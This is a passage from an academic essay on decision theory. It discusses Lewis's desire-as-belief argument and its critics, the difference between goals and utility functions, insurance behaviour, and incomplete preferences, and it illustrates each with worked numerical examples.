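This also limits how far Broome's equation can bring reasons into the theory. Broome recommends it both to Humeans, who think people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and to anti-Humeans, who deny this, because both can accept the equation. But if the bypass is good only because the resident wants the things it would bring, she can't cite its goodness as her reason for wanting those things. Her belief that something is good can be a reason for her basic desires only if goodness doesn't depend on them, and the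 equation doesn't settle whether it does.

### Wanting what one already has

Bradley and Stefánsson also reject Invariance, the assumption behind step 3 of Lewis's proof. In Jeffrey's theory, a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" has a fixed desirability, usually set at 0, because it is never news. The desirabilities of any proposition and its negation, weighted by their probabilities, must average to this value. Suppose a patient waiting for a test result considers good news and bad news equally likely, and gives them desirabilities of 10 and −10. If a nurse's smile raises his probability of good news to 0.9, the desirabilities become 2 and −18, which keeps the gap between them at 20 and the weighted average at 0. Once he is certain of good news, its desirability falls to 0.

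Desirability in Jeffrey's sense measures how much difference the truth of a proposition would make, given what the agent expects. The patient would have paid a lot to make the good news true while he was in doubt, but would pay nothing afterwards, even though he is still glad to be healthy. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that nobody desires what he already has.

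Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a complete description of a possible world includes a hypothesis about what is good, so when we value the world we follow that hypothesis and not our own opinions. For example, he was prepared to place a high value on a world of everlasting pain in which pain is the only good, while giving that world almost no probability. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a description complete enough for this purpose would have to specify whether its own truth would be good. An anti-Humean can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting any such self-referring propositions.

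This reply seems right as long as desirability means what Jeffrey meant by it. Bradley and Stefánsson say that a related refutation by Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi (1995), in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, also depends on Invariance. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis's argument is unsound, because principles Lewis himself accepted disprove one of its essential assumptions.

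Giving up Invariance creates a difficulty for Broome. Learning A does not change any probability that is already conditional on A, so the right-hand side of his equation seems to stay the same, but the left-hand side, the desirability of A, goes to 0. Bradley and Stefánsson's solution is that the propositions about degrees of goodness change their content. When the patient was in doubt, the worlds in which he is healthy were among those "good to degree 10". Once he knows he is healthy, they are "good to degree 0", because he measures from a different starting point. His ranking of the worlds can stay the same, so the change is compatible with the view that the ranking is objective.

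This makes the equation consistent. But they define the worlds that are good to degree 10 as the worlds to which the agent gives a desirability of 10, and if that is all "good" means, the patient's belief that a world is good to degree 10 can't be his reason for desiring it to that degree. Bradley and Stefánsson allow anti-Humeans to add that changes in a person's beliefs about value cause worlds to move from one level to another. Anti-Humeans can consistently say this, but they have to argue for it separately.

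### When "good" depends on who is speaking

Hájek and Pettit had already suggested that the meaning of "good" might shift with the agent's state of mind. They drop Lewis's assumption that, for each A, there is one proposition "A is good", the same for everyone at all times. They treat "good" as an indexical, a word like "I" or "here" whose reference depends on who uses it and when. After the resident talks to her friend, "the bypass would be good" may then express a different proposition, and its probability may still match her desire.

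Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy, because if the proposition can be anything, we need only find one with the right probability. "This coin will land heads" would do for a resident who wants the bypass to degree 1/2. Hájek and Pettit reply that "an easy victory is still a victory", and that some established theories in ethics give the shifting proposition sensible content. Subjectivists, for example, hold that "the bypass would be good" means that the speaker approves of it.

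Subjectivists have trouble explaining disagreement. If John calls the bypass good and Mary denies it, then on their view he is reporting that he approves of it and she is reporting that she doesn't, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit think the two can still have something to argue about if they assume their minds work alike, since a difference in attitude then suggests that one of them has made a mistake. But the subjectivist's view is not much use as an account of reasons. If the resident says she wants the bypass because she approves of it, she hasn't given a reason for approving of it.

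Their other example is more promising. Many consequentialists hold that the right option for an agent is the one with the greatest expected goodness by her own probabilities. On this view, new evidence changes what is right for her, even if it doesn't change what is good. Her belief that an option is right could give her a reason to want it that isn't just a report of her wanting it. Bradley and Stefánsson object that Hájek and Pettit's equation still has only two levels of value, and so fails in the case of Ann and Bob. This is a good objection to the equation, but not to the idea that beliefs about what is right can support desires.

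### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that Lewis's equation and Invariance can both hold if we restrict them. They treat a possible world as a complete set of ordinary facts paired with a complete set of facts about value. They then assume that the probability of each pair is the probability of its ordinary facts multiplied by the probability of its values, so ordinary facts are never evidence about values. If A is purely factual and "A is good" is purely about value, the two remain independent whatever ordinary facts the agent learns. The friend's news about the council could make them dependent only because it mixed fact and value.

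Whether a bypass would be good usually depends on further facts, such as how much traffic it would carry. Bradley and List therefore think the equation is least objectionable when A is a complete description of the ordinary facts. Even then, the independence assumption is hard to accept in general. Suppose a wise aunt who has lived in many places tells Nora that quiet is overrated. The aunt's remark is an ordinary fact, but it might reasonably make Nora less confident that quiet is good. If ordinary facts could never be evidence about values, nobody could learn what to want from testimony.

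When facts and values are correlated and so can't be separated in this way, Bradley and List would give up Invariance instead. Their example is a decathlon, in which an athlete's times and distances are facts and the importance of each event to athletic ability is a question of value. An athlete who expects to jump well and sprint badly may hope that jumping matters more. If she learns that she will sprint well after all, she may hope for the opposite. Her evaluations understandably change with her expectations, so Invariance is least plausible in the cases where Lewis needs it.

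### Belief in goodness and reasons for desire

A Humean can therefore use Lewis's proof only against someone who accepts Invariance and holds that the strength of a desire equals the unconditional probability of one fixed proposition about goodness. An anti-Humean can give up any of these claims and still say that beliefs about value are reasons for desires. Some accounts of desire don't include such an equation. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, discusses Alex Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about normative reasons, and its main rival, the view that when we desire something, it appears valuable to us, much as a wall appears white, and that this appearance is the desire. Each view is meant to explain how a desire can make an action intelligible. Lewis's theorem doesn't establish which view is right, and it doesn't show that basic desires are beyond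 criticism.

Even if Lewis's equation were true, it would leave out much of what people want to know when they ask for reasons. Nora and Felix could be equally confident that the Mill Street flat would be good, even though she cares about quiet and he cares about the walk to work. According to the equation, they would want the flat equally and for the same reason, which is that it would be good.

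## What one utility function hides about goals

If Nora says she wants the Mill Street flat because it would be good, a friend will ask what is good about it, and she will probably name a goal, such as having somewhere quiet enough to record music. A goal is a state of affairs that someone has adopted as worth bringing about. People plan to reach their goals, reach them or fail, and sometimes give them up. They don't do any of this with a utility, which is a number attached to a whole outcome. If an outcome serves several goals, its utility is a single number covering all of them.

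### Two travellers with the same utilities

Marta is choosing between three holidays. She wants to see her sister, which is worth 3 to her, and to learn to sail, which is worth 2. In Lisbon she would see her sister but not learn to sail, at a lake she would learn to sail but not see her sister, and in the mountains she would do neither. Owen is choosing between the same holidays, but he cares only about sunshine. Lisbon has the most, the lake has less, and the mountains have none. His utilities happen to be the same as Marta's, so they rank the three holidays, and every lottery over them, the same way.

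Marta then quarrels with her sister and gives up the goal of seeing her. Lisbon is now worth nothing to Marta, and the lake is the best of the three. The quarrel makes no difference to Owen. If he stops caring about sunshine, he becomes indifferent among the three holidays.

| Holiday | Marta and Owen at first | Marta, after dropping her first goal | Owen, after losing interest in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
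| Lisbon | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lake | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mountains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who knew only the numbers 3, 2 and 0 could not have predicted either change.

A Bayesian will again ask for a finer description of the outcomes, and for some changes this is enough. Suppose the sister moves to Berlin, or achieves Marta's goal early by visiting her in the spring. A week in Lisbon is then a different outcome from the one Marta had in mind, and a detailed enough utility function already assigns it a number. But when Marta drops the goal, the outcomes stay the same and she values them differently. Conditionalization cannot account for this, because it changes only probabilities. The Bayesian could say that Marta learned from the quarrel what her sister is like, and so expects less from a visit. That may be true of Marta, but people also drop goals without learning anything, for example because they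 have taken on too many.

### Building preferences out of goals

The statistician Glenn Shafer thinks decision theorists should start with goals. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argued that people construct their probabilities and preferences as they think about a problem, along with the small world, or simplified description of the problem, in which they make these judgments. Savage had offered his axioms as norms, so many theorists thought it irrelevant that people violate them in experiments. Shafer replied that Savage's argument for the norms depends on empirical assumptions, which the experiments had refuted.

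Shafer concluded that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the person deciding to a gambler in a pure game of chance, who knows the odds and the prizes. The comparison seems apt for an insurer that sells thousands of similar policies, but much less so for a couple deciding whether to have a child, who know neither the odds nor, in any detail, the prizes. As with other arguments by analogy, some of these analyses are convincing, and in other cases a different sort of argument is better.

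Shafer had already worked out an alternative in "Constructive Decision Theory", which he wrote in 1982 but did not publish until 2016. As Denœux (2019) explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, the problem it addresses is that clients have to work out their utilities, though decision analysts often speak of "eliciting" them as if clients already had them in mind. A buyer deciding how much a new car is worth to him, for example, has to consider how likely he is to lose his licence or develop a health problem that stops him driving. His utility for the car is therefore already an average over further possibilities. If he considered those possibilities in more detail, he might arrive at a different figure, and Shafer doubts there is any way to ensure that the two figures agree.

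Shafer defines a goal as a consequence that someone decides to value regardless of what else happens. Marta can adopt the goal of seeing her sister without first working out everything that might follow from the visit. She also doesn't have to discover how much she already wanted to go, because the goal doesn't exist until she adopts it.

To score an option on Shafer's method, we add the weights of the goals it is certain to achieve and subtract the weights of the goals it rules out. Lisbon scores 3 − 2 = 1, the lake scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the mountains score −5, which is the same ranking as before. Now suppose a friend suggests a seaside town, and Marta doesn't know whether her sister would join her there or whether it has a sailing school. The town neither achieves nor rules out either goal, so it scores 0, and Marta can rank it between Lisbon and the lake without assigning any probabilities.

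If Marta has some evidence, she can use what Shafer calls belief functions, which measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The support for a claim and for its negation can add up to less than 1. Suppose a message from Marta's sister supports the claim that the sister will come to the seaside town to degree 0.4, and the claim that she won't to degree 0.1. The other half of Marta's belief is uncommitted, and the goal adds 3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.9 to the town's score.

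When the two degrees of support always add up to 1, they are ordinary probabilities. Denœux shows that Shafer's method then gives the same ranking as expected utility, if the utility of each outcome is the total weight of the goals it satisfies. So once Marta has precise probabilities, Shafer and the Bayesians can agree about what she should do, but they still disagree about whether she had her utilities before she deliberated.

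Weights may be no easier to find than utilities. If Marta doesn't know whether Lisbon is worth 3 or 4 to her, she probably doesn't know whether seeing her sister is worth 3 or 4 either. But when she weighs seeing her sister, she knows what she is putting a number on and can give reasons for thinking it important. Denœux also notes that few people have studied Shafer's theory, so its implications remain uncertain.

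Kim develops his own constructive theory, on which an action is better or worse only relative to the goal the agent has adopted for the decision at hand. Marta can therefore rank three holidays without any idea of how her life as a whole would ideally go. But if the ranking depends so heavily on her goal, she also needs a way to tell whether she has adopted the right one.

### Why people cancel flood insurance

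According to expected utility theory, it makes sense to insure against a ruinous loss, even at a premium somewhat larger than the average loss, because the loss would hurt a household far more than the premium does. It makes little sense to insure against losses the household could easily bear. *Goals and plans in decision making* (Krantz and Kunreuther, 2007) describes several ways in which people do the opposite. Many car owners pay extra for a low deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder has to cover. When Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner raised the minimum deductible for collision policies from $50 to $100, the public objected and the state had to withdraw the rule, although it had reportedly saved consumers millions of dollars. Yet few people in high-risk areas wanted flood insurance when the American government began to subsidize it after 1968.

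Another example is the flight insurance that travellers buy at airports. It typically costs $5 to $10 per $100,000 of cover on one flight, so $500,000 of cover costs $25 to $50. A general policy that pays $500,000 for a death in any accident on a plane or other common carrier, and includes other benefits, costs about $12 for a month.

Krantz and Kunreuther explain purchases of flight insurance by nonfinancial goals. A policy may give a nervous traveller peace of mind, or show her family that she cares about them. These goals are on her mind at the airport, and Krantz and Kunreuther suspect that the policies would sell much less well in grocery stores. The purchase may be reasonable if she has such goals wherever she is, but it was probably a mistake if she regrets it as soon as she gets home.

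In their model, a person lists the plans available to her and the goals that matter to her at the time. She then considers how likely each plan is to achieve each goal, and how much she values the goal. One way to combine these is to multiply each probability by the value of the goal and add the results. Their main illustration is a homeowner who faces, each year, a 9% chance of a flood that does little damage, a 4% chance of a damaging flood and a 2% chance of a destructive one. The probabilities in this table come from their example, and the values are invented:

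| Goal | Chance if insured | Chance if uninsured | Value soon after a flood | Value some years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a catastrophic loss | 1 | 0.98 | 10 | 10 |
| Avoid constant worry about floods | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Avoid even a small loss | 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Feel justified in one's decision | 0.15 | 0.85 | 2 | 2 |

An insured homeowner always takes a small loss, because she pays the premium. She feels justified in buying insurance only if a flood comes, which has a probability of 0.15. Soon after a flood, insurance scores 14.3 and going without scores 12.35, so she buys a policy. Some years later she has stopped worrying about floods, so insurance scores only 11.3 and she cancels.

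Many homeowners do behave like this, buying flood insurance after a flood and cancelling it after several dry years. According to Krantz and Kunreuther, most people who cancel say that the probability and consequences of a flood are about the same as before, and they are generally right. If so, their goals have changed in importance while their beliefs have stayed the same, much as Marta's did when she quarrelled with her sister. The obvious Bayesian explanation, that they have come to think another flood less likely, would then be wrong for most of them.

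This explanation is plausible, but if we can add any goal to the list and let its value vary with the circumstances, we can account for almost any purchase after the event. The model is more informative when it makes predictions. For example, Krantz and Kunreuther expect people who place a very high value on avoiding catastrophe to keep their policies if the cost is modest. In the table, raising that value from 10 to 100 makes the homeowner renew even after she has stopped worrying. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure how much people value each goal without inferring it from whether they renew.

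Krantz and Kunreuther also allow for people who don't add up values at all. Someone might compare two policies by counting the goals that each serves better. Suppose she does this with three policies:

| Policy | Avoiding a catastrophic loss | Avoiding regret over a modest loss | Keeping the premium low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | OK | Poor |
| B | OK | Poor | Excellent |
| C | Poor | Excellent | OK |

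Suppose someone with three goals compares policies two at a time and prefers the one that does better on more goals. If A beats B on two goals, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, her preferences form a cycle, which exposes her to a sure loss. Some people do seem to choose by counting goals. But as advice, counting is worse than adding up values, because it ignores how much each goal matters and how much better one policy is than another. Thinking in terms of separate goals does not by itself produce good decisions, and the Bayesian demand for coherence identifies a real fault in the counting method.

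### Splitting one function into several

Bayesians have their own way of representing several goals. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in a standard textbook of 1976, developed multi-attribute utility theory, which breaks a utility function into parts for the different features, or attributes, of an outcome. In its simplest form the parts are added:

U(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

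Here x₁ is the level of the first attribute, u₁ measures how good that level is on a scale from 0 to 1, and k₁ is the attribute's weight. Marta's attributes are whether she sees her sister (weight 3) and whether she learns to sail (weight 2). When she drops the goal of seeing her sister, its weight becomes 0, so a Bayesian who knows the parts can predict that she will choose the lake. Krantz and Kunreuther concede that if a person's goals are stable, a function of this kind may represent the trade-offs between them at least approximately.

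The additive form requires additive independence, which means that the agent's preferences between gambles depend only on how likely each attribute is to take each of its values, and not on which values occur together. Suppose Marta can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her a holiday with both her sister and sailing or a holiday with neither. The second gives her a holiday with only her sister or a holiday with only sailing. Both tosses give her an even chance of seeing her sister and an even chance of sailing, so under additive independence she must be indifferent between them. If a holiday with both is worth 5, she is indifferent, because each toss has an expected utility of 2.5. But if she thinks each would add less to a holiday that already included the other, she will prefer the second toss, which guarantees her one of them.

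A weaker condition, utility independence, requires only that Marta's preferences between gambles over one attribute not depend on the levels of the others. Her utility function may then include products as well as sums. If a holiday with both her sister and sailing is worth only 4 to her, we can write her utility as 3 for her sister, plus 2 for sailing, minus 1 if she has both. But even this condition can fail. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) consider it often implausible. They describe a buyer who would be happy with any house that is cheap enough, but would accept a more expensive one only if it is both well situated and well equipped. If an expensive house is well situated, its facilities may decide whether this buyer accepts it, but if it is badly situated, they may make no difference.

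Krantz and Kunreuther's main objection is that people find it hard to assign utilities to complicated outcomes. Without insurance, for example, a damaging flood would bring a large financial loss, acute fear, a great deal of hassle and major regret, on top of years of worry. Few people could say how bad all of this would be together. The objection is weaker when the additive form applies, since the analyst can then ask about each attribute separately, and stronger when the attributes interact or the goals have no fixed rate of exchange.

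Goals are also harder to recover from utilities when they interact. Suppose Marta assigns a utility of 3 to a holiday with her sister but no sailing, 2 to one with sailing but not her sister, 4 to one with both and 0 to one with neither. The holiday with both might be worth only 4 because her sister hates boats and would sulk, which would reduce the value of sailing to 1. Or it might be because sailing would leave Marta too tired to enjoy her sister's company, which would reduce the value of seeing her to 2. If Marta then drops the goal of seeing her sister, a holiday with both is worth 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. To tell which case applies, a Bayesian would have to add sulking and tiredness to the list of attributes, and would find out that they belong there by asking Marta why she answered 4.

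### Defining goals by preferences

A more ambitious reply defines goals in terms of preferences. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, did this for AI planning programs, which at the time mostly searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve a given goal. A program with only goals cannot choose between two plans that both succeed, and has no guidance when no plan will succeed. In their example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get them quickly or after hours of effort, and might slip on a peel along the way. Some outcomes in which it has bananas are therefore worse than some in which it doesn't.

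On their definition, a proposition is a goal if the agent prefers it to be true rather than false, other things being equal. More exactly, it is a goal if, for any two outcomes that differ only in whether the proposition is true, the agent ranks the one in which it is true at least as high as the other. The goal is strict if she ranks the outcome in which it is true higher in at least one such pair. The monkey can have the goal of getting bananas without preferring every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them.

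Whether something counts as a goal depends on how we describe outcomes. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when he is out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. If we describe outcomes by whether he is wearing a raincoat and whether he is out in the rain, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because his preference reverses when he is out of the rain. Suppose we instead use the features "out of the rain with a raincoat" and "out of the rain without one". If we hold both fixed, whether he wears a raincoat can vary only when he is out in the rain, where he always prefers to wear it. Wearing a raincoat now counts as a goal, though his preferences haven't changed.

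One of their remedies is to look for a more fundamental goal, such as staying dry. This works well in the example, but we find that goal by asking why he wants the raincoat. His preferences about raincoats and rain would be the same if he wanted to protect an expensive suit and didn't mind getting wet.

Wellman and Doyle also show how little of a person's preferences we can recover from her goals alone. From Marta's two goals we can infer that, if everything else is equal, a holiday with both her sister and sailing is at least as good as a holiday with just one of them, which is at least as good as a holiday with neither. But we can't infer that she prefers Lisbon to the lake without knowing how much each goal matters to her. We also can't always divide a goal into smaller ones. A cook may want pasta and sauce together without wanting either alone.

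They acknowledge that their definition covers only part of what people mean by a goal. Adopting a goal means committing to pursue it as well as finding it desirable, and their definition leaves out the commitment. Marta may prefer, other things being equal, that a stranger's roses win a prize. By their definition this is one of her goals, although she doesn't intend to do anything about it. Because adopting a goal involves commitment, she can also abandon one while still finding it desirable. For example, she might give up learning to sail because she has no time this year, but still think it would be nice to know how.

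Wellman and Doyle's view also makes it hard to use goals as reasons. They regard preferences as fundamental and goals as a useful approximation to them, which is nearly the reverse of Shafer's view. If Marta's goal is only a pattern in her preferences, she can't explain the pattern by citing the goal. This is a problem if she wants to explain why she prefers Lisbon, but not for someone checking whether a planning program acts sensibly.

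### Meeting an uncertain target

Bordley and LiCalzi reply by proving that anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms can be described as pursuing a single goal, which is to meet a target. The agent may be uncertain what the target is.

Suppose Ines has to support her father and does not yet know how much his care will cost. She gives a salary of 40 thousand a utility of 0.5, 60 thousand a utility of 0.8, and 80 thousand a utility of 1. We can read each utility as the probability that the salary will be enough. The probability is then 0.5 that she needs 40 thousand, 0.3 that she needs 60 thousand, and 0.2 that she needs 80 thousand.

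Now she compares a job that pays 60 thousand for certain with a job on commission that is equally likely to pay 40 or 80 thousand. The commission job has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the same calculation gives the probability that it will pay enough. The steady job scores 0.8 on either reading, so she should take it. A Bayesian would usually say that she is averse to risk because each extra thousand is worth less to her than the last. On the target reading, she is cautious because she thinks a low target is more likely than a high one.

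The general proof is short:

1. Savage's theorem gives the agent a probability function and a utility function. The zero and unit of the utility function are arbitrary, so we can choose a scale on which no utility is below 0 and the best outcome has a utility of 1.
2. On this scale, utility rises with the agent's ranking of outcomes and ends at 1. It therefore has the mathematical form of a cumulative probability, the probability that some uncertain quantity is no higher than a given level.
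3. We introduce a target whose cumulative probabilities are these utilities, and which is independent of the results of the agent's choices.
4. The probability that an act meets the target is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability of the outcome times the probability that the outcome is good enough. This sum is the act's expected utility.

We therefore can't tell from an agent's preferences whether she is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting a target. This answers any critic who thinks that people who pursue goals must violate the Bayesian axioms. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a target in mind. Someone who simply enjoys having money could have the same utilities as Ines, and we could still construct a target for him.

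The requirement in step 3 that the target be independent is important. Suppose Ines will need 40 thousand if inflation is low and 80 thousand if it is high, and thinks the two equally likely. One job pays exactly what she will need in each case. Another pays 80 thousand if inflation is low and 40 thousand if it is high. Both give her an even chance of either salary, so any utility function over salaries alone ranks them equally. Yet the first job is certain to meet her target, and the second has only a 0.5 chance. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest measuring salaries by what they will buy, or setting a separate target for each level of inflation. Either remedy works, but we would not know one was needed unless we knew what Ines wanted the money for.

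### The same utilities from different goals

Ravi gives the three salaries the same utilities as Ines, but he has three goals. He wants to pay his rent, which takes a salary of 40 thousand and has a weight of 0.5. He wants his daughter to have music lessons, which takes 60 thousand and has a weight of 0.3. He also wants a boat, which takes 80 thousand and has a weight of 0.2. Each salary's utility is the sum of the weights of the goals it would achieve, which gives 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Carl has the same utilities, but he just likes money, and likes each extra thousand a little less than the one before.

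For all three people, the utility function assigns the right value to every salary, and to every gamble between salaries whose outcome is unrelated to what Ines will need. But we can't tell from it which goals led to those values, so we can't tell what would change them. If the nursing home tells Ines that her father's care requires a salary of 60 thousand, her utilities become 0, 1 and 1. If Ravi gives up the idea of a boat, a salary of 80 thousand becomes worth no more to him than one of 60 thousand. Neither event should affect Carl's utilities.

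These changes also differ in kind. Ines has learned something, and she should conditionalize on it to revise her probability that a salary is enough. On the target reading, evidence can therefore be a reason to change a utility. Ravi has dropped a goal without learning anything about what he needs, and facts about the price of boats need not settle whether he was right to drop it.

The difference matters when people have to decide together. Bordley and LiCalzi describe an academic department whose members share the target of excellence, defined as a place in the top five of a national ranking. The members may still disagree about how many publications and good teaching evaluations this will take. In another department, each professor may just want to promote their own reputation. A professor in either department might give a certain number of publications a utility of 0.8. Her colleagues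 can show her evidence that the figure is too high if it is her estimate of the chance that the department will reach the top five, but they will have to negotiate with her if it describes what she wants for her own career.

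## Goals that cannot be put on one scale

Marta's goals have fixed weights, so a single utility function can rank her holidays even though it doesn't show her goals. Some people can't say how much one goal matters compared with another. Hanna, a cellist, wants to play in excellent concerts and to look after her elderly parents. An orchestra in a distant city has offered her a job, and so has a music school in her parents' village. After weeks of thought, she prefers neither job, but she doesn't think they are equally good. Decision theorists call preferences like Hanna's *incomplete* because they leave some pairs of options unranked.

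The standard representation theorems don't apply to Hanna, because completeness is one of their axioms. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Its defenders often say that people do choose in the end. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory* (not Shafer's paper of the same title), reply that we recognize indecision in ourselves and others, so a theory that claims to describe tastes should allow for it. If both employers want an answer by Friday, Hanna will have to pick a job, perhaps by tossing a coin, but she still won't have a preference between them. Nau says in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that someone with incomplete preferences should choose a preferred option if there is one, but she need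 not prefer the option she chooses.

### The small-improvement test

An indifferent person also prefers neither option, so we need a way to tell indifference from a gap in someone's preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) describes a person with no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot, she will prefer that pot, which shows that she was indifferent before. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave her without a preference. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives a similar example. Most of us have no clear preference between losing our hearing and losing the ability to walk, and an extra £10 with one of these losses wouldn't give us one.

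The test relies on transitivity. If Hanna considered the city job and the village job equally good, anything better than the city job would also have to be better than the village job. So if she doesn't prefer a slightly better city job to the village job, either she wasn't indifferent or her preferences aren't transitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly which conditions of rationality must hold for the test to reveal incompleteness. They also argue that a person who fails it may still be able to choose rationally.

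People might also fail the test because their answers fluctuate from one moment to the next. We could then treat their preferences as complete and attribute the gaps to random error. But Cailloux and Destercke point out in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) that people's preferences also change systematically when the same options are presented differently, which random error doesn't explain.

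### Two goals and a range of weights

Suppose Hanna scores each job on her two goals. She then hears that the orchestra might improve its offer with more solo work and an extra free weekend each month to visit her parents. The last three columns give each job's total score when concerts have a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and her parents have the rest.

| Job | Concerts | Parents | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
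|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City (A) | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Village (B) | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Improved city (A+) | 11 | 3 | 5.4 | 7 | 8.6 |

If *w* is the weight of concerts, the city job scores 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 8*w*. The improved city job scores 3 + 8*w* and the village job 9 − 6*w*. Hanna is sure that *w* is at least 0.3 and at most 0.7, but no figure in that range seems more accurate to her than the others. She therefore prefers one job to another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range.

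The improved city job scores one point higher than the original at every weight, so she prefers it. The original city job scores higher than the village job only if *w* is above 0.5, and the improved one does so only if *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Since her range includes weights on both sides of each figure, she ranks neither version of the city job against the village job.

No single utility function can describe these preferences. It must give the improved city job a higher number than the original. Any number it gives the village job will then be lower than the improved city job's or higher than the original's, so the function will rank a pair that Hanna leaves unranked. Treating the unranked pairs as ties doesn't help, because both city jobs would have the same number as the village job, and so the same number as each other. Wentworth and Lorell explain the same problem in *Why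 Not Subagents?* with someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between either of them and anchovy.

A Bayesian might say that Hanna has an exact weight but doesn't know it. If she thinks all the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are equally likely, she can average over them, as she would with any other uncertainty. The average weight is 0.5, at which the improved city job scores 7 and the village job 6, so she should prefer the improved city job. This is good advice if there is a fact for her to be uncertain about, such as how much she would miss her parents. But the philosopher Ruth Chang, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), describes someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and is asked which tastes better to her. She may find that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. She doesn't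 seem to be missing any fact that would settle the comparison.

### Sets of utility functions

If one utility function won't do, we can use several. Each weight in Hanna's range gives a different utility function, and she prefers an option when all of them rank it higher. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that this method works quite generally. They keep transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but drop completeness. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these conditions, and the set of possible outcomes is finite or similarly well behaved, there is a set of utility functions such that:

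the agent ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's on every function in the set

If the utility functions disagree about which of two lotteries is better, the agent leaves that pair unranked. Aumann's 1962 theorem was weaker because it gave only a single function. That function always assigns the preferred lottery a higher expected utility, but it also ranks the pairs the agent leaves unranked, so we can't tell from it which pairs those are. Evren and Ok later proved a similar result for choices that don't involve lotteries. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) uses their result to model consumers.

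This approach has an odd consequence for gambles. Suppose Hanna could also take a job in a nearby town that scores 6 on each goal, and so 6 at every weight. She doesn't rank it against the improved city job, which scores from 5.4 to 8.6 depending on the weight, or against the village job, which scores from 4.8 to 7.2. But a coin toss between those two jobs has an expected score of 6 + *w*, which is above 6 at every weight. According to the theorem, she must prefer the coin toss to the town job, even though she doesn't prefer either of the two jobs to the town job.

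Lederman thinks we should find this troubling. Under his proposed axiom, Negative Dominance, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. So a theorist who allows incomplete preferences may have to revise other axioms too.

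Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss a related puzzle. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the city contract and which contains the village contract, and someone then slightly improves the contract in the left envelope. Each envelope is equally likely to hold either contract, but the left one holds an improved version. But however the coin landed, Hanna doesn't prefer the job in the left envelope to the job in the right one. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must still prefer the left envelope. Using the set of utility functions leads to the same conclusion.

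### Conflict, incommensurability, parity and vagueness

The theorem doesn't explain why Hanna's preferences have gaps. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi attributes gaps like hers to unresolved conflict between a person's values. On his view, Hanna is committed to both goals and hasn't settled how to trade them off, so she should suspend judgment, as she would about a factual question she couldn't yet answer. She may resolve the conflict later through further inquiry. If she has to choose before then, Levi allows any option that is best on at least one of the utility functions she hasn't ruled out, and she can use a secondary consideration to choose among those options. With all the jobs on offer, she could take the improved city job or the village job, but not the town job. No single job is better than the town job at every weight in her range, but at each weight either the improved city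 job or the village job is better.

Joseph Raz did not expect further inquiry to close such gaps. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. He thinks some relationships depend on incommensurability. For example, someone who would put a price on time with a friend has, in his view, misunderstood friendship. A person who refuses money for an afternoon with a friend may simply rank the friend far above the money, which would be a preference and not a gap. Hanna, however, doesn't rank either job far above the other. On Raz's view, her reasons make both jobs eligible, and the choice between them is up to her.

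Chang argues that options like these can be compared. She starts with Mozart and a very bad sculptor, whom she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly the more creative of the two. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. If one sculptor in the series can be compared with Mozart, she argues, the next can be too, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo. But neither is more creative than the other, and the small-improvement test suggests they aren't equally creative. She concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

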